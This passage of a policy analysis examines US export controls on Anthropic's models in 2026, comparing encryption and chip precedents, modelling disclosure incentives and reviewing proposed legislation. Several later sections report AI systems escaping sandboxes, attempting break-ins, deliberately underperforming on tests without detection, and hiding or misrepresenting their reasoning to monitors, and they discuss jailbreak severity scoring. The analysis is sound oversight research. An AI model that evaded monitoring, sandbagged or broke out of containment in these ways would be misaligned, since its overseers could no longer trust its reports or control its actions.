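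The clearest example of companies getting better treatment in return for a promise is the encryption export policy of late 1996. That autumn, President Clinton's Executive Order 13026 moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Commerce published its terms on 30 December. For two years, a company could export products with 56-bit keys if it committed to building and marketing key recovery and submitted a business plan with milestones. Key recovery lets a third party, and therefore investigators with legal authority, obtain the key to someone's data. Commerce gave permission for six months at a time and renewed it only if the company was making progress.

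Two firms with identical 56-bit products could therefore have different rights to sell them abroad. The permission was valuable because a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. The promise concerned products that the company would build later, so it did not make the exported product any easier for the NSA to read. Officials were using access to foreign markets to reward cooperation with their policy.

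This resembles the government's complaint in June 2026 that Anthropic would not cooperate while OpenAI did two weeks later. But the 1996 terms were public, and any company could read them before deciding whether to accept, whereas Anthropic had a few hours of telephone calls.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation showed that a machine costing less than $250,000 could find a 56-bit key in under three days. Two months later the White House dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products, and in January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed retail products with keys of any length to go to most destinations after one review. By then, after years of lobbying by software companies, more than 250 members of the House had co-sponsored a bill to relax the controls. The change these companies won applied to the whole industry, including firms that had not lobbied.

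Foreign competition strengthened the case against export controls on encryption. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999, at least 167 of them with strong encryption. Clinton had already determined in his 1996 order that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products were available, and that courts could not review the question without exposing secrets. The government therefore set aside foreign availability as a legal objection, but customers could still buy from foreign suppliers.

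The courts played a smaller part. Phil Karn, an engineer, asked to export a book containing encryption source code and a disk containing the same code. The State Department allowed the export of the book but not the disk. Karn argued that the difference was irrational, but a federal judge in Washington rejected his claim in 1996, even though the code differed only in format.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, did better by challenging how much discretion officials had. He wanted to publish an encryption program he had written as a student at Berkeley. A district court held that source code was speech, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials almost unlimited discretion and provided too little judicial review. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but, as with Legion, the government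 changed its policy before the courts had finished reviewing it. Commerce loosened the rules, and the dispute ended in 2003 without a final ruling on whether the scheme was constitutional. Bernstein's argument also fits a programmer publishing code better than a customer paying for a hosted service.

### Advanced chips

On 26 August 2022 the government told Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, that it needed a licence to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China and Russia. Nvidia disclosed this in a securities filing five days later and estimated that about $400 million of sales to China that quarter were at risk. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips. AMD, its main American rival, reported a similar requirement that blocked its MI250 chip but not the older MI100.

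Officials used private letters to put two competitors under much the same restriction within days. On 7 October, six weeks after Nvidia's notice, BIS announced a public rule with numerical thresholds that applied to everyone. Just Security describes this sequence, private letters followed by a public rule, as the usual one. The June episode differed because OpenAI is not known to have received a letter, and Commerce lifted Anthropic's without publishing a rule.

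Because the thresholds were public, Nvidia could design a chip to fall just below them. It soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections, and BIS had to rewrite the thresholds a year later. But publishing the thresholds also let both Nvidia and AMD know which chips they could sell.

Listing does not guarantee equal treatment when companies apply for licences. BIS put Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and electronics company, on its Entity List in 2019, so American suppliers needed licences to sell to it. Intel obtained a licence to supply processors for Huawei's laptops near the end of Trump's first term. Sources told Reuters in March 2024 that AMD applied for a similar licence in early 2021, after President Biden had taken office, and never got an answer. Reuters also saw figures showing that laptops with AMD chips fell from 47.1% of Huawei's laptop sales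 in 2020 to 9.3% in the first half of 2023, while those with Intel chips rose to 90.7%.

Nobody has shown that officials preferred Intel. The reported dates suggest that Intel simply applied under an administration that was still granting such licences, while AMD applied under one that had become stricter. AMD spent three years at a disadvantage that it could not easily challenge in court. Commerce ended the disparity in May 2024 by revoking Intel's licence rather than granting one to AMD. This is the closest precedent to the contrast between Anthropic and OpenAI, and the disparity did not require hostility towards AMD.

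Lobbying and money were more visible in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and AMD reported the same requirement for its MI308. Nvidia expected to record charges of up to $5.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump in July, and within days both companies said the government would approve licences. In August Trump said he had asked Nvidia for 20% of the revenue from these sales and settled for 15%. AMD accepted the same share.

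Nvidia described the arrangement less definitely in its next quarterly filing, reporting that it had received some licences and that officials expected the 15%, but that no regulation required it. The legal basis was doubtful because the 2018 act prohibits fees for submitting or considering a licence application, and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. But a company that wanted the licence had little reason to sue over the payment. In December 2025 Trump announced similar terms for the more powerful H200, with the government receiving 25%.

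Nvidia and AMD received equal terms in August, but the terms had no clear connection to security. If a chip would help China's army, giving the US Treasury 15% of the price does not make it safer. This precedent weakens any assumption that officials impose and lift export controls based only on danger. It also suggests that personal access to the president can help a whole industry, since AMD benefited from a change that Huang had lobbied for. No payment or similar bargain is publicly known to have been part of Anthropic's release in June.

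### Foreign availability

An export control denies a buyer little if the buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere. Export-control lawyers call the existence of such equivalents abroad foreign availability, and Congress wrote in the 2018 act that unilateral controls on items widely available abroad are generally less effective. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, applies the idea to AI by contrasting two ways of deciding what to control. Officials can ask whether a model gives an adversary anything new, or they can control every model with a dangerous capability, regardless of what else is available.

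Anthropic's defence in June and the security professionals' open letter both depended on the first approach. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, the professionals called Anthropic's models "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and said Chinese open-weight models were only months behind the best American ones.

Hoefer thinks the case for controlling any dangerous capability is harder to dismiss than its critics admit. Nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof that a model offers something new may act too late. This approach is also easier to administer, because officials need not track every rival product in the world. But if the capability alone justifies control, officials have to control every model that has it, and they left GPT-5.5 on sale.

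Some of the substitutes available in June were American, whereas in the encryption dispute American companies had complained about competitors in Europe and Israel that Washington could not regulate. A foreign customer who lost Fable 5 on 12 June could switch the same evening to GPT-5.5, an American product that Commerce could have restricted with a second letter. For any task that both models did equally well, restricting only one moved the customer to a competitor and kept nothing from an adversary. The order made more sense for writing exploits, where public tests suggested that Anthropic's models had a real lead. Either way, officials needed to compare the models before deciding, and they have published no comparison.

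### Where hosted models differ

Both precedents involve products that leave the seller's control. American officials can do little about a chip once it reaches Shenzhen, or a copy of PGP once it reaches Oslo, which is a good reason to be strict before the sale. Anthropic kept control of Fable 5 after its release, so officials could use milder measures and wait for better evidence at less risk. The case for milder measures or waiting is weaker if an attacker can do irreversible harm in a single session, or if a competitor can distil the model before anyone notices.

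The same continuing control makes an order more disruptive. Nvidia's customers kept the chips they had bought in 2022, but Anthropic's customers lost a service in the middle of their work. A chipmaker can also resolve officials' concerns about a chip's speed only by selling a slower chip. Anthropic could train a new filter and restore its product within weeks, which made the controls easier to lift but also gave officials a way to bargain over the model's design.

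The chip controls and the rule on Anthropic's models differed most in their domestic effects. Nvidia could stop shipping to China and keep selling to Americans because chip sales could be restricted by destination. An American firm could buy an A100 without asking where its engineers were born. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so an export rule closed its domestic market too. If it had kept the models running for Americans only, its business customers would have had a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised them to check whether foreign employees or contractors could use the models indirectly, through coding tools or automated systems.

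## Do unequal controls make companies disclose less?

Four days after the order against Anthropic, an anonymous legal expert on cybersecurity predicted that it would discourage AI companies from working with the government. The expert asked why any developer would collaborate if it thought officials were testing models badly and then acting aggressively on the results (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Neil Chilson, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, expected companies to spend their time pleasing regulators instead of customers.

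A developer faces a disclosure penalty if revealing what its model can do makes government control more likely or more severe. Developers who expect such a penalty have a reason to reveal less, but nobody has shown that unequal controls reduced disclosure. In the months after the order, both Anthropic and OpenAI published a good deal of unflattering information about their models.

### The theory of disclosure

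Economic theory gives one good reason to expect companies to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that a seller who can prove a product's quality will usually do so, even if it is mediocre. Suppose that AI models have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, that each developer can prove its own score for free, and that customers pay more for a model they believe is safer. If no developer published its score, customers would assume that each model had the average score of 50. Developers with scores above 50 would then publish them, which would leave an average of 25 among the rest. Those above 25 would publish next, and so on until only the developer with the worst model had nothing to gain. Economists call this unravelling, and it happens because customers infer that a developer who doesn't publish has a low score.

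Officials could draw the same inference and assume the worst about any developer that would not describe its model's hacking ability. Keeping quiet would then offer no protection. A disclosure penalty can exist only if officials treat a company as safe when they have heard nothing alarming about it.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early when disclosure harms the company that discloses, for example by helping its competitors. If publishing a score does a developer as much harm as losing 10 points, every developer with a score below 20 stays silent. Customers assume that these silent developers average 10, and a developer with a score of 19 would be left with the equivalent of only 9 by publishing. A release control that follows disclosure also harms developers, but mainly those with alarming results, so it discourages the disclosures that matter most.

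In 1985 Ronald Dye identified another obstacle: outsiders may not know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose a quarter of developers never tested their models. Developers with scores below about 33 can keep quiet and pass for untested. The two groups are the same size, and the low scorers average about 17 while the untested models average 50, so customers assume a score of about 33 for any silent developer. Dye's point applies well to hacking ability, because tests are expensive and outsiders often cannot tell which ones a developer has run.

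All three results assume that companies may stay silent but cannot lie. This assumption is roughly true for a benchmark that outsiders can repeat, but much less so for a developer's overall judgement that a risk is "low".

Governments can also change the incentive to disclose. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell argued in 1994 that people who report their own violations should pay slightly less than they could expect to pay, on average, if they kept quiet. If inspectors catch one polluter in ten and fine those they catch $1,000, a polluter who confesses should pay just under $100. Polluters then prefer to confess, the law deters pollution about as well as before, and inspectors need not investigate those who have come forward. A disclosure penalty does the reverse, because it leaves a company that reports worse off than one that does not. But Kaplow and Shavell were writing about violations that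 had already happened. A dangerous capability is not a violation, and a government with good reason to restrict a model cannot ignore the danger to reward the company for disclosing it.

### A simple model

A developer compares what it gains from disclosing a dangerous capability with the extra control it expects as a result. It discloses when

B + qF > (pd − ps)C

Here B is the benefit of disclosing, such as customers' trust, and C is the company's loss from a government control. The chance of control is pd after disclosure and ps after silence, so pd − ps measures the disclosure penalty. q is the chance that somebody discovers a concealed danger, and F is the penalty for concealing it.

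The inequality comes from comparing the expected outcomes of disclosure and silence. A developer that discloses gains B and expects to lose pd × C to controls. A developer that stays silent expects to lose ps × C to controls and q × F to penalties. Disclosure is better for the developer when B − pdC > −psC − qF.

The numbers below are invented. In every case B is 50, C is 400 and pd is 0.30.

| Situation | Gain from disclosing | Expected cost of extra control | Choice |
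|---|---|---|---|
| Silence lowers the chance of control to 0.05, and nobody penalises concealment | 50 | 0.25 × 400 = 100 | Silence |
| The government tests every developer alike, so the chance of control after silence is also 0.30 | 50 | 0 | Disclosure |
| Silence still lowers the chance of control to 0.05, but concealment carries a 0.2 chance of discovery and a penalty of 300 | 50 + 60 = 110 | 100 | Disclosure |

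In this example, equal testing leads the developer to disclose without making anyone's treatment milder. A developer that discloses still faces a 30% chance of control, but it no longer gains by staying silent. Testing does not have to be perfectly equal, because with these numbers the developer discloses once the chance of control after silence rises above 17.5%.

Penalties encourage disclosure only if they are large or discovery is likely. If the amounts in the table are in millions of dollars and the chance of discovery is 20%, California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would add $200,000 to the gain from disclosing, and the developer would stay silent. The European Union's maximum of 3% of annual worldwide sales would be $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion, which is the penalty used in the table. But if the chance of discovery fell to 16%, the gain would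 drop to $98 million and the developer would again do better by staying silent. These laws also punish only breaches of particular duties, so a developer could withhold some information without risking a fine.

The model's weak point is that no developer knows pd or ps. The government has kept its framework secret, so companies have to guess from a few cases, and Anthropic's case supports opposite guesses. One rival might conclude that Anthropic suffered for its warnings about Mythos. Another might note that Amazon's report led to the order, and that Amazon could have found the same bypass even if Anthropic had described Fable 5 as a harmless writing assistant. If customers and outside testers will discover the danger anyway, ps is close to pd and a company gains little by keeping quiet.

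### Ways to disclose less

Developers usually have options between full disclosure and none. The most harmful way to disclose less is to test less. A developer that never checks whether its model can write exploits has no result to hide, and nobody can accuse it of lying, but neither the developer nor anyone else learns of the danger. Reduced testing is also the hardest change to detect, because outsiders would have to know which tests to expect.

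A developer can report the same facts in softer wording, which is less likely to alarm an official who reads only the summary. It might also delay publication until its model has many customers, hoping officials will hesitate to disrupt them. That probably wouldn't work, since the June order took Fable 5 away from customers who had already started using it.

A company can share information with the government but not the public. This is sensible for details that would help an attacker, but it doesn't help the company avoid release controls, because officials impose those controls. A company that feared them would have more reason to withhold information from officials than from the public. When a company withholds information only from the public, fear of rivals or bad publicity is usually a better explanation than fear of controls.

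Finally, a developer can keep the model for its own use. The government would then have no product to order off the market, but the developer would give up the income from selling access.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Aviation has long tried to learn about dangers by protecting the people who report them. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their approach instructions. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had narrowly survived the same mistake, but that airline warned only its own pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead.

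NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension if the violation involved no crime or accident and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. NASA has received more than two million reports.

The number shows that people will report mistakes under these conditions, but not how many they would have reported without protection or how many crashes the reports prevented. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes a 2004 finding by Congress's auditors that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for evaluating the scheme's effectiveness. The comparison with AI is also loose, because the protection covers a pilot's accidental lapse, whereas a developer builds a capable model on purpose and wants to keep selling it.

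### The environmental audit policy

The evidence about companies is better. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy, which reduces or waives the fine when a company promptly reports a violation it has found, corrects it and takes steps to prevent another. The agency also gives a loose assurance that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Between 1997 and 2003 nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations, from missing paperwork to failure to install required pollution controls.

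Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found that inspectors paid less attention to facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had reported themselves, and that those facilities then complied better with the law. In the published version of the study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they concluded that the improvement justified the lighter enforcement.

An earlier version, Toffel and Short's working paper *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), found strong effects among facilities with clean records, which had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution and fewer inspections. It found no such evidence for facilities with poor records. Disclosure was not randomly assigned, so some facilities that came forward may already have been improving.

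In this programme, disclosing made a good company less likely to attract government attention, the opposite of what AI developers are supposed to have learned in June. EPA staff understood that the programme depended on this, and one told the researchers that the agency had to avoid seeming to be "picking on companies who participate".

Leniency was only part of the reason companies came forward. According to earlier research that Toffel and Short summarise, facilities were more likely to report their own violations after a recent inspection or prosecution, or when the EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. The agency deliberately used this effect when it wrote to small steel mills, offering them a chance to report violations before it increased inspections. In the model's terms, the offer made staying silent less attractive.

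The record on serious problems is less encouraging, because companies using the EPA's policy mostly reported minor violations, more often involving paperwork than emissions. AI developers could similarly publish long lists of small faults while keeping quiet about the few capabilities that might lead to an order. The EPA probably made this worse by excluding the most harmful violations, but it would have had trouble defending a programme that forgave those too.

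### What the companies published after June

The companies' own danger ratings went up after the order.

| | Before 12 June | After 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's rating for hacking | "High" for GPT-5.5 | "High" for GPT-5.6 Sol, then "Critical" for GPT-6 Astra |
| When OpenAI announced its highest rating | On the day of release | As a possibility 27 days before release, and as a conclusion two days before |
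| Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misalignment, when a model acts against its developer's intentions | "Very low" | "Low" |

OpenAI saw the government take a rival's products offline, and then limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request. This could have given it a reason to play down danger, but on 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before.

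OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and explained it. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because the model might have seen the flaws in that benchmark during training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. While working on the new test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In an assessment by experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer behind it. In April, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.5 never completed an exploit against software of this kind. The company thus continued to publish specific results when they became much more alarming.

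Some of what OpenAI published reflected badly on products already on sale. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests designed to elicit this, while Astra never did. At Astra's launch, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) included among its seven main points that the new model was harder to monitor. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, and when instructed to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. The company kept adding to the system card after the launch, including new alignment test results on 22 September (OpenAI, 2026).

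Anthropic is the better test of whether punishment discourages openness, because it received the order. Before June, it described its models' dangers starkly. In April, Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests the company's models for dangers, told Axios that Mythos Preview was "extremely autonomous" and could find tens of thousands of vulnerabilities (*Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*, 2026).

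On 14 August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page account of the dangers from its models. The report included a section on unreleased models, one of which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also admitted that it was less confident than before in its assessment of that model, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal website, highlights the company's admission that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a filter for chemical and biological requests. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists several other embarrassing episodes, including one in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources.

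The company also searched for its own accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts found the three break-ins it disclosed in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, staff found a fourth in transcripts the scan had missed. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious.

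Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the summer as a reversal of roles. OpenAI was slowing a release for safety reasons, while Anthropic, traditionally the more cautious in public, said it had no need to pause if it followed its safeguards. Anthropic's statement appeared in the same report that raised its estimate of risk, and in September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down. This weakens the case that the order had made Anthropic less outspoken about risk.

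All this is good evidence against a general fall in disclosure, but weaker evidence that the order had no effect, because other pressures to disclose were growing over the same months. Without the order, the companies might have disclosed even more. The European Commission had begun to enforce the AI Act, and the victims of some incidents could have revealed them. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which can make a company more candid with investors or more eager to reassure customers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) predicted that their public statements would swing between optimism and caution.

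OpenAI's experience may also have changed what developers expect. It gave a model its highest danger rating, announced this in advance and released the model two days after confirming the rating. The government issued no public order in response. By then, the August framework was supposed to subject every comparable closed model to review. Under the simple model of disclosure, developers should still disclose in that situation, because silence would no longer make controls less likely. But the framework is voluntary and secret, so OpenAI may have disclosed the rating for other reasons.

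### Evidence that the public did not see

The most troubling signs come from material that Anthropic showed outside reviewers but left out of its public reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

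The public report therefore gave readers too favourable an impression of one of Anthropic's main protections. Anthropic could have disclosed more, but this is not evidence that its disclosure has declined since June. Showing a decline would require a similar comparison with an earlier report. Anthropic also did not suppress the criticism. It had the right to veto or redact the review, but it redacted nothing.

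METR's later work comes closer to a comparison over time. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

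The two studies differed in subject and access, so comparing them may overstate how sharply openness fell. The November study examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is among the things competitors would most like to know. Anthropic also gave METR extensive private data for it, so METR may have seen more than before, while the public saw a smaller share of what METR saw. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is the cost of helping competitors that Verrecchia described, and it is unrelated to government control.

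The clearest example of a company using softer wording in public than internally comes from the same research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in its public risk report, said AI had sped up its research by a factor of less than two. The internal version gave a central estimate just under two but added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

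The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold. A company has an obvious interest in describing a borderline result as below its own threshold, whether or not the government threatens it. The June order was about hacking, and no official has publicly threatened a similar order over the speed of AI research.

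Outside scrutiny of Anthropic's reports also began before the order. In May METR (2026) published two versions of a review of the February risk report and expected the company to revise the public text. Comparing the private and public versions of each report could eventually show whether the gap between them is growing. So far METR has made this comparison for only a few reports from one company, and the models, the reviewers' access and the law all changed during that time.

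Outside testers also make concealment riskier. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found unauthorised actions in nine of 43 cyber test runs with Mythos 5. Anthropic published its analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October. It could not have kept the problem quiet, because the institute had found and published it first. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) listed Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute among those that announced serious failures to contain AI agents that summer. LawAI's US policy director, Mackenzie Arnold, still thought voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and wanted compulsory reporting with powers to investigate. He objected that voluntary reports can establish little, but did not claim that companies had begun to report less.

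### Keeping models internal

By November, some staff at both companies wanted to stop releasing their best models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debate. They said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to make them safe enough to release. Some of the most advanced had reportedly hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it to satisfy human monitors. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

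The reason Mills reports for this is the difficulty of controlling the models, rather than fear of a government order. It therefore differs from the retreat into secrecy that critics of the June order predicted, though it may look similar. Several employees worried instead that executives would put profits first and release models too soon. To explain Model 2, the stronger internal model in its August report, Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release.

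The simple model also suggests that fear of control is a weak reason to withhold a valuable product. With the numbers in the first row of the table, a developer that releases quietly expects to lose 20 to controls (0.05 × 400). If it has to disclose the danger, it expects to lose 120 but gains 50 from disclosing, a net loss of 70. It would keep a model internal to avoid control only if sales were worth less than 20, or less than 70 where disclosure is unavoidable. A leading model's revenue would probably be much larger than either amount. An order could also restrict internal use, since the June letter covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

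Wider use of internal-only models would leave the public knowing less, whatever the motive. Customers such as Amazon could not test them, and developers usually publish a system card only when they release a model. Under the American framework, government testers review models shortly before release, so they might never see one that stays internal. Such models would still be dangerous. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's models were unreleased when they attacked Hugging Face.

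Companies can still describe such models, as Anthropic did with Model 2. California's SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the office does not have to publish them.

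## Ways to treat similar models alike, and the objections

Critics of the June order want officials to treat similar models alike, but they mean different things by that. Officials could restrict every model above a set level of danger, restrict no models at all, or test every model the same way and decide based on the results. On 12 June, a threshold would have taken GPT-5.5 offline along with Fable 5 if both models exceeded it, while a rule against release restrictions would have left both on sale. Under a common testing procedure, testers would have tried Amazon's technique on both models, and officials might still have restricted only one.

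### What equal treatment could mean

A single threshold leaves officials little to decide, so they have little chance to favour anyone. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed one in 2025. Their bill would require developers to take part in a federal safety evaluation before selling an advanced model, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). It covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to LegisLetter's summary, *S. 2938*. Developers would have to hand over whatever the evaluation programme requested, including the weights, and would owe at least $1 million for each day they deployed a model without complying.

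A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies also wants one binding standard. In a 16 September letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026), it asked for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. The groups argued that companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust and should not write their own rules.

Computing power is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same trained model, so any computing threshold would treat them the same, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. A threshold based on hacking skill would have the same problem.

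One objection to restricting any model is that others quickly catch up. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a foreign-policy think tank, cites researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. On that estimate, anyone could download a model with Mythos' abilities within a year. The article argues that restrictions meanwhile concentrate power in a few companies and agencies, and divert money and attention from fixing vulnerable software. It notes that the administration proposed cutting the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by $700 million.

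The Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, as the first model of its kind. Its argument is stronger against long restrictions than short ones. It says that maintainers already struggle to keep up with reports of flaws. If so, a few extra months before attackers get the same tools would be valuable, provided that somebody uses the time to repair software.

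Supporters of a common procedure accept that similar models may end up with different restrictions if their safeguards differ. A developer has less reason to improve its safeguards if officials ignore them. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, because it can adapt as models and safety practices change. Under the bill, licensed outsiders would judge whether each developer's own safety framework is adequate, and the law would not fix technical standards. Anthropic called for strong regulation "applied equally across frontier model developers" when it announced Fable 5's return, and also proposed a way to judge jailbreaks by their severity. A common procedure fits the evidence from June better than a threshold does, because the models differed at least as much in safeguards and availability as in measured skill. But it requires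 more judgement, and officials can hide favouritism in their judgements unless they have to explain them.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

On 12 June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to settle how serious Amazon's finding was. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: two for what the attacker gets (capability gain and breadth) and two for how soon it could cause harm (ease of weaponisation and discoverability).

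Suppose a tester rewords a request that a model should refuse, and the model lists the flaws in an open-source program. Two weaker public models find the same flaws. The tester has told only the developer.

| Criterion | What it measures | Score for this finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models | Low, because weaker models find the same flaws |
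| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks the technique unlocks | Low, if it works only for reviewing code |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much human effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | Uncertain: the wording works first time, but somebody still has to write the exploit |
| Discoverability | How easily other people could obtain the technique | Low for now, but high once someone posts the wording online |

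This finding would probably not justify taking a model offline, but Anthropic's outline does not explain how to combine the four scores. Each criterion could be scored from 0 to 3 and the scores added. If the wording leaked and an attack needed little more work, the finding would score 0, 0, 3 and 3, a total of 6. A universal jailbreak that gave attackers powerful new abilities, but that only specialists could find and use after many attempts, would score 3, 3, 0 and 0, which is also 6. The universal jailbreak is worse, because a technique that gives attackers nothing new does little harm however many people know it. Multiplying the scores would not help, since both findings would get zero. A usable scale would have to give capability gain more weight than the other criteria.

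A low score for capability gain means little until testers have tried the same wording on software that weaker models cannot break. The score also depends on which tools are already available. If one company has released a capable model with poor safeguards, a similar failure at another company helps attackers less and so scores lower. This is a reasonable way to measure added danger, but it excuses one developer's carelessness because another developer was also careless.

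On 30 June Anthropic described the scale as a work in progress and promised more details soon. It said it would immediately start deploying preliminary protections for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers were using to devastate power grids or banks. It did not propose a score at which a government should intervene. By early December no finished version was publicly known, and no government was known to have adopted the scale. Anthropic invited other developers to join, but OpenAI was not among the partners it named. A scale that only one of the two rivals used would do little to make their treatment equal.

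### Common tests

Government testers could also give every leading model the same tests before release. The June executive order's classified hacking benchmark is a start. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that a compulsory system would need, as its foundation, a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous.

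The tests may not yet be good enough for governments to rely on them this much. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. The objection is stronger for biology than for hacking, where the UK AI Security Institute already tests several companies' models on the same simulated attacks. Even an imperfect test would have helped in June if officials had given it to both companies' models, since they could at least have compared the results.

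### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three major proposals for frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act has the longest history. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists both Republicans and Democrats as sponsors of the July version, which is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has since revised the bill, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the revision.

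| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | In the July text, the Commerce Secretary, by emergency order | The government, by withholding approval | The Commerce Secretary |
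| On what evidence | In the July text, a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | An evaluation before release | Tests against government safety standards, before internal or public use |
| What appeal | In the July text, orders must state how to get them lifted, and other clauses allow for setting them aside | Ordinary court review of agency decisions, unless the bill excludes it | The sponsors promise due process |

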